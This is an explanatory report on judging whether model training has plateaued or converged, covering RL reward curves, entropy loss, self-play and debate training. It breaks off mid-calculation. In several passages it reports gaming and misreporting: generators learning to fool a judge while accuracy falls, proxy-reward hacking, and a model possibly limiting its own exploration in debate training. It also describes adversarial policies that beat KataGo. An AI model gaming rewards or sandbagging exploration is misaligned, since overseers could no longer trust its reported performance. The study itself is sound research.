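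On five types of grammatical contrast, the model with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on the unfamiliar phrases 100 to 900 steps later than on the familiar ones, while the total training loss fell smoothly. Dividing the same pairs at random did not reproduce the delay. The team started with 67 sets of pairs and excluded those that the models learned very early or not at all, so the experiment shows that such delays occur but not how common they are. The delays were also far shorter than in classic grokking.

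In a safety case, developers cannot infer from a smooth total loss that any particular skill has stopped improving. If the safety of debate depends on one rare skill, such as spotting a certain type of flawed argument, they would need to measure that skill separately.

### Whether a jump is predictable

A progress measure is a quantity that changes gradually before the loss or accuracy jumps. A measure that could distinguish a plateau that will end from one that won't would be very useful, but most existing measures depend on knowing the solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, explains that researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss requires the five frequencies that the finished network uses, and Gopalani and Hu's attention measure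 requires the correct positions, but someone in the middle of an ordinary run doesn't know either.

Even knowing the solution, Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the jump would come. They add that their measures took a lot of manual work and apply only to small networks on one task. The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues doesn't need anyone to specify a skill in advance, but it finds breakthroughs only in hindsight, because it uses checkpoints from the whole run and discards directions of movement that didn't lower the loss by the end.

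A few quantities can be measured during training without knowing the solution, including the largest weight change, the total size of the weights and the similarity of routes through a model's experts. If any of them is still changing on a plateau, there is some reason to keep training. Even if none of them is changing much, the model may be near a saddle. In the two-weight network, each weight has moved by less than 0.006 after 20 updates, but 60 updates later the network has almost solved its task.

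## Plateaus in reinforcement learning

The networks in the earlier examples of plateaus were trained on correct answers, so every update could push them towards a solution. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, so if the model almost never produces a better solution, its reward can stay flat for a very long time. A flat reward curve is therefore weaker evidence of an optimum than a flat loss curve.

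### Why rare solutions stay rare

Consider a model with a single weight, w, that gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Ordinary training lowers the loss −ln p, whose slope has size 1 − p. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one raises the expected return, p, whose slope is p(1 − p). At p = 0.001, the slope of the loss has size 0.999 and the slope of the expected return is about 0.001.

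The table shows how long each kind of training takes to raise p to 50% with exact gradients. Time is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

| Starting p | Time when training on the right answer | Time when training on reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 10,017 |

Making the right answer ten times rarer adds about 2.3 to the wait in ordinary training, but makes the wait in reinforcement learning roughly ten times as long. Measuring the gradient doesn't help much to distinguish this plateau from convergence. The slope of the return is about 0.001 on the plateau, and it is about the same when the probability of the right answer is 0.999 and the model has almost nothing left to learn.

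Real training has to estimate the gradient from actual attempts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for problems with checkable answers, does this as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, often 16.
2. A program scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm gives each attempt an advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
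4. An update makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each of the others' is about −0.26, so a single success strongly affects the update. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

If each attempt finds a solution with probability p, N independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001, a group of 16 misses the solution about 98% of the time and a group of 512 about 60% of the time. The problem would have to come up about 63 times, on average, for a group of 16 to contain a success. Larger groups can find rarer solutions, but even 512 attempts would miss a one-in-a-million solution 99.95% of the time.

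If the model stayed the same, 32 groups of 16 sampled answers would be as likely to contain the solution as one group of 512. But the model changes after each group, and raising the probability of answers that earned a reward can lower the probability of answers it hasn't tried.

### Restarting a plateaued run with more attempts

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tested whether more attempts per problem would help a run that had levelled off. They started from a language model with 1.5 billion weights that had trained for 3,000 steps under ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning. They continued training it with either 16 attempts per problem, as before, or 512 (the BroRL recipe). Both runs used 64 H100 GPUs. The reasoning score comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of tasks that a program can check.

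| Attempts per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The run with 16 attempts gained only 0.33 points in maths from about 8,600 GPU-hours of extra training, and its reasoning score rose at first and then fell. All three scores were still rising after about 11,100 GPU-hours in the run with 512 attempts. That run lasted longer, but it was already ahead on every score after 98 hours.

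Liu and colleagues compared the two recipes at about 140 hours each, on more than 10,000 problem instances. The recipe with 512 attempts had a success rate on a single attempt that was 0.33 percentage points higher, a small difference but too consistent to be chance. On some of the tests neither recipe brought steady gains, and the team suggests that even 512 attempts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

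They explain the gain by how an update affects answers the model didn't sample. In their analysis of a single update, sampled answers can only increase the total probability of correct answers, but unsampled ones can reduce it. If the sampled answers earn a positive reward on balance, the update lowers the probability of all the others, including correct ones. An unsampled answer with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to this effect on average, where N is the number of samples, so taking more samples reduces it. The analysis treats each answer as a single token, whereas a worked solution to a maths problem contains many.

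Some of the improvement might come from lower gradient noise rather than better exploration. Each step of the 512-attempt run used a quarter as many problems but eight times as many attempts in total. The team also raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. In the earlier one-weight model of gradient noise, these two changes would lower the noise floor by a factor of about 2.8.

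Whatever the cause, small updates from the plateaued weights improved the model. This is evidence that the plateau was not a local optimum, but it isn't conclusive, because both continued runs also allowed the model twice as much text as before.

### What a fitted curve can predict

Reward curves can still be a good guide to what more of the same training will do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with computing. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training. To these measurements they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

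R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the first 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run closely followed the predicted curve. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean solving every problem on every attempt.

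The fitted value of B was 1.70. Far above C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), so the calculation for pretraining applies here too. The remaining gain is about five times the improvement from the last tenth of the compute, compared with 25 times in pretraining. Doubling the compute achieves 69% of that remaining gain, compared with 22% in pretraining. If a run is known to follow this curve, levelling off is therefore better evidence than in pretraining that the recipe can yield little more improvement.

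But the ceiling depends on the recipe. One program generates the model's attempts and another computes the updates, and small numerical differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When Khatri and colleagues kept the problems and reward the same but used 32-bit precision for the model's final layer in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of one recipe suggested an error margin of about 0.02, so the increase was large. The plateau at 0.52 therefore reflected the limit of the recipe rather than the optimum of the objective.

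The size of the effect also depended on the rest of the training recipe. Removing the precision fix from ScaleRL, the team's final recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model but hurt a larger one.

Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 lifted ScaleRL's ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but the larger-batch run needed over four times as much computing to make half of its gain. A recipe with a higher ceiling can look worse early in training. Varying the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed, barely changed the curves. This fits the suspicion that batch size contributed to BroRL's gain, though 32 attempts is far fewer than BroRL's 512.

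Khatri and colleagues usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits, partly because less stable recipes often plateaued too soon or strayed from the curve during that period. Some recipes also became unstable later. The predictions worked for runs that stayed stable, but nobody can assume at the start of a new kind of training that it will stay stable.

Even in a stable run, it can be hard to tell whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling because every doubling of compute raises performance by the same amount. They trained a model with 14 billion weights in two runs, one on maths problems alone and one on maths and coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute.

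Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear and sigmoid curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for maths.

A log-linear curve also looks increasingly flat on a plot with linear axes. However long the run has been, doubling the compute adds about 6.6 times as much as the last tenth of the run did. Khatri and colleagues had an easier case because they could fit a bend that was already in their data. By their fitted constants, the first half of the large run produced about 93% of the eventual gain.

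### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning can also cause its own plateaus by making the model's attempts more alike. Researchers measure the variety by entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it chose. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.056 if one of them has a probability of 99%, and to zero if the model always picks the same token.

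Training reduces entropy even when the reward doesn't favour one solution over another. Suppose that a model uses method A in 30% of attempts and method B in 1%, that both always work, and that the other 69% of attempts fail. The average reward is 0.31. With exact gradients, training strengthens each option in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

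- Method A: 0.30 × 0.69 = 0.207
- Method B: 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069

Training therefore reinforces A thirty times as strongly as B, only because the model already used A more. B becomes somewhat more common at first, as failures become rarer, but its probability starts to fall once about half of all attempts succeed. The return rises throughout, even if B is the only method that would also work on harder problems.

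Cheng and colleagues found a similar narrowing in practice. They compared the 14-billion-weight model before and after the maths training, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers, so training didn't only narrow the range.

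Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula that relates performance R to entropy H:

R = −a × e^H + b

On this account, the model trades variety, measured as entropy, for performance, which reaches a ceiling of b − a when no variety is left. Cui and colleagues report that in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

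Several experiments support the idea that lost variety causes some plateaus. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight maths model with and without a bonus that kept entropy near its starting level. Without the bonus, accuracy on competition problems rose quickly, then plateaued below the other run's. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, reports that limiting the fall in entropy improved average results by 2.0% for a 7-billion-weight model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-weight one. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), runs with lower entropy throughout training also ended with lower performance.

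In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made entropy follow a chosen schedule. They proved that, for small updates, reinforcing an answer to which the model already assigns a high enough probability reduces entropy, while penalising it increases entropy. Their method therefore left better-scoring attempts out of the update when entropy fell too low, and worse-scoring ones when it rose too high. A schedule that slowly lowered entropy worked best, and improvement lasted up to four times longer before a plateau.

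Entropy is nevertheless a poor gauge of whether training has finished. Jin and colleagues found that its correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on one year's competition problems, 0.05 on the next year's and −0.89 on a coding test. Khatri and colleagues found that two runs with different batch sizes had almost the same entropy at each step, although the run with the larger batch performed much better. Experiments that change entropy directly are more convincing than the correlations, but they show only that a loss of entropy is one cause of plateaus.

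Training problems can also become too easy. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that GRPO's learning signal vanishes when every attempt at a problem succeeds, just as it does when every attempt fails. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on maths problems of a kind it already solved 82.5% of the time. Standard GRPO raised its accuracy on AIME25, a much harder competition, from 21.5% to 26.6%. They then made half of the attempts more varied by choosing with equal probability among the most likely next tokens. With the same training problems, accuracy on AIME25 reached 41.7%. The standard run had little training reward left to gain, even though the model could still become much better at maths.

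A model might also limit its exploration itself, which the debate safety case treats as its main gap.

### Telling a stalled run from a saturated one

The scores within each group of attempts at the same problem can help explain a flat curve. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, calls a run stalled if all attempts at a problem get the same score, so that nothing drives learning. In a saturated run, attempts still get different scores, but the average is close to a ceiling. Verma's run on grade-school maths problems saturated at about 94 to 95% accuracy.

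Verma recommends three checks before changing the algorithm:

1. Do the attempts finish, or does the length limit cut them off?
2. Does the scoring program find the answer in the text?
3. Do scores differ within groups?

In one of Verma's runs on arithmetic puzzles, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt, so none could earn a proper score. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were too long, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. The earlier run's curve was flat because of the token limit, not the model's ability.

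Stalled and saturated runs are harder to tell apart near a perfect score. If a model solves every problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in about 44% of groups. At 99%, they do so in about 85% of groups. Developers therefore need separate counts of the groups in which every attempt fails and those in which every attempt succeeds. The average pass rate alone can mislead them, because a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a steady pass rate of 50% and no learning signal.

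The BroRL experiment shows how much of the training signal can be missing on a plateau. When the model made 16 attempts per problem, only 41% of attempts belonged to groups with both successes and failures, compared with 62% when it made 512. Researchers can use such counts to check whether the model is still receiving a signal from what it tries, but not to find a better strategy that it never tries.

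### When the reward is not the goal

In the maths experiments, the reward came from checking the final answer. But for many tasks, developers can only reward a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with what they want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes a simple warning sign: the proxy reward rises from one point in training to the next while an independent measure of performance falls. The paper notes that this sign doesn't appear in every case, since a model may exploit the proxy from the start or raise its score without making the work any better or worse.

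The proxy reward and the true reward can diverge quickly. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), standard reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, where it levelled off. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to 0.00 after two. The proxy curve alone would have looked like that of a successful run, with a fast rise and then a plateau. A method that restricted updates to trusted directions prevented this decline, keeping the true reward at 0.529 after two passes.

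Verma describes a case in which a model gets a small reward for the right format and a larger one for the right answer. If the problems are too hard, the model learns the format perfectly while its accuracy stays near zero. The total reward rises and then flattens, even though the model hasn't learned to solve the problems.

Debate training rewards winning the judge's verdict as a proxy for giving a true answer. Even if the debaters reached a real local equilibrium at winning verdicts, their answers could have become less accurate without the reward curve showing it. Developers would therefore also need to track accuracy on questions whose answers they already know. Asking people to judge the outputs is a weaker check, because training on verdicts may also make false answers more convincing to them.

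## When two players are trained against each other

In the training described so far, the task mostly stayed the same while the model improved. When two players train against each other, each player's task is to beat the other, so the task gets harder as the opponent improves. Rewards can therefore stay level whether both players are improving quickly or neither is improving.

### Win rates against a moving opponent

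In symmetric self-play, a program learns a game such as Go by playing against a copy of itself. If there are no draws and the copies take turns moving first, each wins 50% of games on average, whether they play like beginners or champions. The win rate against the current opponent is therefore no evidence for or against progress or convergence.

In an asymmetric game, the win rate can settle at a value other than 50%, but it is hardly more useful as evidence of convergence. Suppose that the first player has skill a, the second has skill b, and the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). With a = 0.4 and b = 0, the first player wins about 60% of games. If training adds 5 to both skills, it still wins about 60%, although it would now beat the earlier version of its opponent more than 99% of the time. A change in the win rate is also hard to interpret, because a player wins more often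 both when it improves and when its opponent gets worse.

One way around this is to test a player against versions saved earlier or later in the run. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early experiment with debate training, measured the debaters' skill this way. The method works well if skill is a single quantity, as in the formula above. But in rock-paper-scissors, a player that keeps switching to whatever beats its last choice will always defeat the version just before it without getting any better.

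### Players that circle an equilibrium

The same thing can happen with gradients. Suppose that one player chooses a number x and wants to lower

f(x, y) = xy

while the other chooses y and wants to raise it. At x = y = 0, neither player can gain by changing its own number, because the product stays zero. This is the equilibrium.

The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If one player moves x down its slope and the other moves y up its slope, both in very small steps, x changes at a rate of −y and y at a rate of x. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at a rate of −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever.

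With simultaneous steps of size η, the updates are

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring both and adding them gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). Over 1,000 steps, the distance grows by a factor of about 145 at η = 0.1, but by only 5% at η = 0.01. If the players take turns updating instead, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero.

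A smoothed reward curve would hide nearly all of this. With η = 0.01 and a starting distance of 1, the second player's reward swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 every 314 steps, but its average over 314 steps stays within about 0.003 of zero for the first thousand steps. Zero is also the reward at the equilibrium, so the smoothed curve is flat and at the right level. The gradient norm is more informative because it equals the distance from the equilibrium, which never falls.

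### Monitoring adversarial networks

Developers of generative adversarial networks (GANs), a leading method for generating images in the late 2010s, faced this problem. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. If the generator's images are perfect, the discriminator can do no better than answer 50% every time, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. But an untrained discriminator that answers 50% to everything has the same loss, however bad the images are.

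Because the losses did not track quality, developers often judged progress by looking at samples. Researchers also devised scores for the quality and variety of the images, but *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) points out that these scores don't show whether the two networks have reached an equilibrium.

The duality gap is a measure designed for that purpose. Write F(g, d) for the payoff that the discriminator d tries to raise and the generator g tries to lower. Then

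duality gap = max F(g, d′) − min F(g′, d)

where the maximum is over all possible discriminators d′ and the minimum over all possible generators g′. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) explains that the gap is never negative and is zero at an equilibrium where neither network can gain by any change. In the game xy, if both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, the gap is |x| + |y|. For players circling at a distance of 1, it stays between 1 and 1.41 while their average reward is zero.

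Computing the gap exactly is NP-hard for real networks, so researchers estimate it by searching for better opponents. Vanishing gradients can stall this search and make the gap look smaller than it is, but slightly perturbing the networks first helps. The 2021 paper also found that GANs may not converge to this kind of equilibrium, especially on high-dimensional data, so a gap above zero doesn't necessarily mean the generator is bad.

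### Exploitability

The corresponding measure for a single player is exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can win against that player than against perfect play. If one player's gain is the other's loss and the game has an equilibrium, the duality gap is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

Researchers estimate exploitability by freezing the player and training a new opponent solely to beat it. In a symmetric game without draws, perfect players win half their games against each other, so if the opponent wins 97%, the frozen player's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. The estimate is a lower bound because a better opponent might win more.

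Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned mainly through self-play, using over 15,000 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics chip). It beat other superhuman programs early in its training and kept getting stronger.

The new opponent started from random weights and trained against successively later versions of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network while planning moves but had no access to the weights. The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

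They then trained another opponent against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The table shows how the opponent did against KataGo without the patch. A visit is one step of the search that KataGo runs before choosing a move, so more visits mean stronger play.

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
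| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The opponent used only 600 visits and played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture.

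The weakness didn't depend on the opponent's computing power. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Defences that held only against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old opponent won only some of the games in which KataGo used almost no search. But a version of that opponent trained for about 1,155 more GPU-days won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

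*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer. New attackers beat every defended program in many or most games.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
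| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The 42% in the table is the win rate of a different opponent that had trained for longer.

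In the nine-round experiment, the researchers stopped training each defender when its win rate levelled off. With 256 visits, the defenders quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the latest attacker. This plateau showed that a defender had largely learned to beat that attacker, but gave little indication of how well it would do against attackers it had not faced.

Measurements of exploitability can also mislead. Three of the intermediate defenders looked robust because their attackers did badly, but the final attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers got stuck in local minima. Evidence that a player has converged can therefore depend on whether the opponent used to test it has converged.

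These results show that a player can improve for a long time and still be far from a global equilibrium. They don't show that KataGo had reached a local equilibrium, because it was still improving. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself may cause the weakness, since playing an opponent with the same strengths and habits does little to make a program explore. They reached this view partly by elimination, after the vision transformer was found to have the same weakness, and they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

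### What levelling off would mean in debate

In prover-estimator debate, diminishing returns mean different things for the two players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their accuracy guarantee for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover, as leader, commits to a policy and the estimator then responds as well as it can. The estimator has therefore reached diminishing returns when no change to its policy would do noticeably better against the current prover. The prover has reached them when no change to its policy would raise its payoff once the estimator has had time to respond. Gains the prover makes for a few updates by exploiting a slow estimator do not count as progress by this standard.

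For this reason they recommend several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. The game xy shows why this could help. Suppose both numbers must stay between −1 and 1, and the second player always gives its best reply, which is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The first player then faces a payoff of |x|, so each update moves x closer to zero by η until it is within one step. The second player's number keeps jumping between −1 and 1, but the first player's number stops circling. For neural networks, though, the best reply has to be found by training, and the paper doesn't prove how much training would be enough.

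The suggested check on the prover's payoff would also need very precise measurement. In the earlier example with three levels and ρ = 4, a prover that can answer every question and subclaim honestly can secure an average payoff of at least 1/4⁴, or about 0.0039. A good enough estimator can limit the average payoff of a prover that is right only 90% of the time to about 0.0035, plus a small error term.

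The players could also stop at a local equilibrium that is not a global one. Take the earlier loss with two minima and add a second player, who wants to raise

3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32 − y²

At x = −1 and y = 0 the payoff is 27, and neither player can gain by a small change. But the first player could lower the payoff to 0 by jumping to x = 2. In debate, a prover might always argue from published studies, and the estimator might have learned to assess only those arguments. A misleading argument from computer code might then win easily, but no small change to the prover's weights would produce one. KataGo's ring of stones was a similar weakness.

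It remains open whether SGD would reach a Stackelberg equilibrium in debate training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions algorithms from 2023 for learning the equilibrium of a debate game, but this theory falls well short of a proof for language models.

### Learning curves from debate training

In an early experiment, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models with 1 to 8 billion weights on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear trend.

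They describe some of the outcomes as "non-informative equilibria", but their measurements suggest that the curves were flat simply because the models had barely learned to play. The prover's policy hardly changed from its starting point. In the main run it received at most 20 updates, one for every five rounds of training. A sample debate contained subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%.

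Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural and not just due to scale. Their experiment can't settle this because, as they acknowledge, it was limited by small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims rather than to minimise the prover's payoff, so the game differed from the one in the theorem.

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind did produce learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a simpler form of debate, in which a generator solves a maths problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged each debate eight times. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

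Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to fool the judge. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that peak. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from different points in the run because they could not tell from a stable win rate when learning had stopped. Later generators did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed generator for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling. Accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time as the generator's performance.

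This is much better evidence of diminishing returns than a flat reward curve, because it separates the two players' progress. But all the opponents came from the same run, so the comparison could miss a weakness that only a different kind of opponent would exploit. Years of self-play missed such a weakness in KataGo. Buhl and colleagues suggest training the estimator further against a frozen prover, but as a check for exploration hacking, not as evidence for C3.2.

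The two roles also shared one set of weights. If a change that helps the generator harms the critic, their updates can cancel out, and the weights can stop changing even though each role could still improve if it had its own weights. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the roles may interfere with each other's learning.

Even a real plateau would depend on the game's rules. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long answers. The main runs limited critiques to 50–150 words. The critic's reward still levelled off early, so the researchers trained the critic separately with access to the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers don't know why the generator's accuracy levelled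 off below what training on correct answers achieved.

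## What a spot check of outputs can show

The debate safety case supports its claim of a local equilibrium partly by checking that the outputs look roughly reasonable. In practice, this is a spot check, where a person or another model reads a small sample. Spot checks are good at catching runs that have gone badly wrong, but they are much weaker evidence that a run has reached an optimum, because a model's outputs usually become reasonable long before it stops improving.

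### Faults that don't show in the curve

A training curve reduces each batch to a single number, so different faults can produce the same flat line. Reading a few outputs is often enough to tell them apart. Gopalani and Hu's small transformers produced repetitive output during their plateau, and in Verma's arithmetic run every answer broke off at the token limit. It is just as easy to notice when a model gives the same answer to every question.

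A spot check can also reveal that the objective is wrong. In 2019, a coding mistake at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2 on human preferences. The model kept writing fluent English, but it soon produced only sexually explicit text, which the researchers had told their raters to score very low. Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed, but the researchers were asleep and found out only after the run finished.

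Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, warns that training "fails silently". Ordinary software often stops with an error message when something is wrong, but a misconfigured network usually trains anyway and works a bit worse. In one of his examples, an indexing mistake gives a language model the token it is supposed to predict. The training loss would fall close to zero because the model only has to copy that token. The model would have nothing to copy when writing new text, so its output would be nonsense and a spot check would expose the bug immediately.

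Other bugs on Karpathy's list would probably pass a spot check:

- A program mirrors some training images but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can learn to recognise mirrored images and mirror its predictions to match, so it still works quite well.
- A program mixes information between unrelated examples in a batch. The network typically learns to ignore the other examples.
- A program caps the loss when it should cap the gradient, so the model stops learning from the examples it finds hardest.

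Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a more recent case, from the training of SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion weights. The run had a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, which splits the weights of each layer across several GPUs. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), every GPU used the same random seed, when each should have had its own. After a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than expected, and the team had to restart the run from the beginning.

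The model was still learning, but less well than it should have been. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about the playbook, says that the team caught the bug only because they were carefully comparing the model's progress. Reading the outputs would probably not have been enough, since they may have been reasonable for a small model in the middle of training. To find a fault like this, developers need to know how good the model should be by that point. *Plumbline* (2026), a paper on checking that language-model training works correctly, also cites one of the specialised tools available, nnTrace, which looks for silent bugs in training spread over many machines.

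### Why reasonable outputs are weak evidence of an optimum

The Chinchilla-sized model from the earlier table had a predicted loss of 1.974 after 1.4 trillion tokens and 1.931 after 14 trillion. Ten times as much data therefore raises the typical probability it gives to the next token from 13.9% to 14.5%. That difference would be hard to see in a page of text. BroRL's extra attempts raised single-attempt success by 0.33 percentage points, which is also far too small a gain to notice by eye.

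Suppose a reader looks at 20 outputs and passes the model if all of them seem reasonable. A converged model whose outputs are reasonable 99% of the time passes with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. An earlier version whose outputs are reasonable 97% of the time passes about 54% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is only about 1.5, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is the converged version rather than the earlier one. A model with a bug that ruins half of its outputs passes about once in a million checks. Here the likelihood ratio in favor of the converged model is over 800,000, so a pass practically rules out the bug.

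In Karpathy's experience, networks keep improving for an unintuitively long time after the validation loss seems to be levelling off. He once accidentally left a model training over the winter break, and by January it was the best in its field. This is a single anecdote, but presumably nothing in the outputs before the break had shown how much the model would still improve.

### How many outputs it takes

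A reader who finds no faults in a sample can calculate how common faults might still be. If a share f of all outputs is faulty, n independent outputs are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n. The largest f that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 50 outputs contain no faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fault rate is 5.8%, so a model that fails on one question in twenty could still pass. To rule out a fault rate above 0.1%, the error rate in the earlier sabotage example, at the same confidence level, a reader would need to see about 3,000 outputs with no faults.

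The outputs also have to be independent. Ten answers to each of five questions make 50 outputs, but a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong every time. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, those 50 outputs carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

To find out whether a model is still improving, the reader has to compare two checkpoints, which takes many more outputs. Suppose that the earlier checkpoint answers 80% of questions correctly and the later one 82%. With n independent answers from each, the variance of the measured difference is

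(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18)/n = 0.3076/n

A standard two-sided test reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time if the checkpoints are equally good. To detect a real gap 80% of the time, the true gap must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This requires

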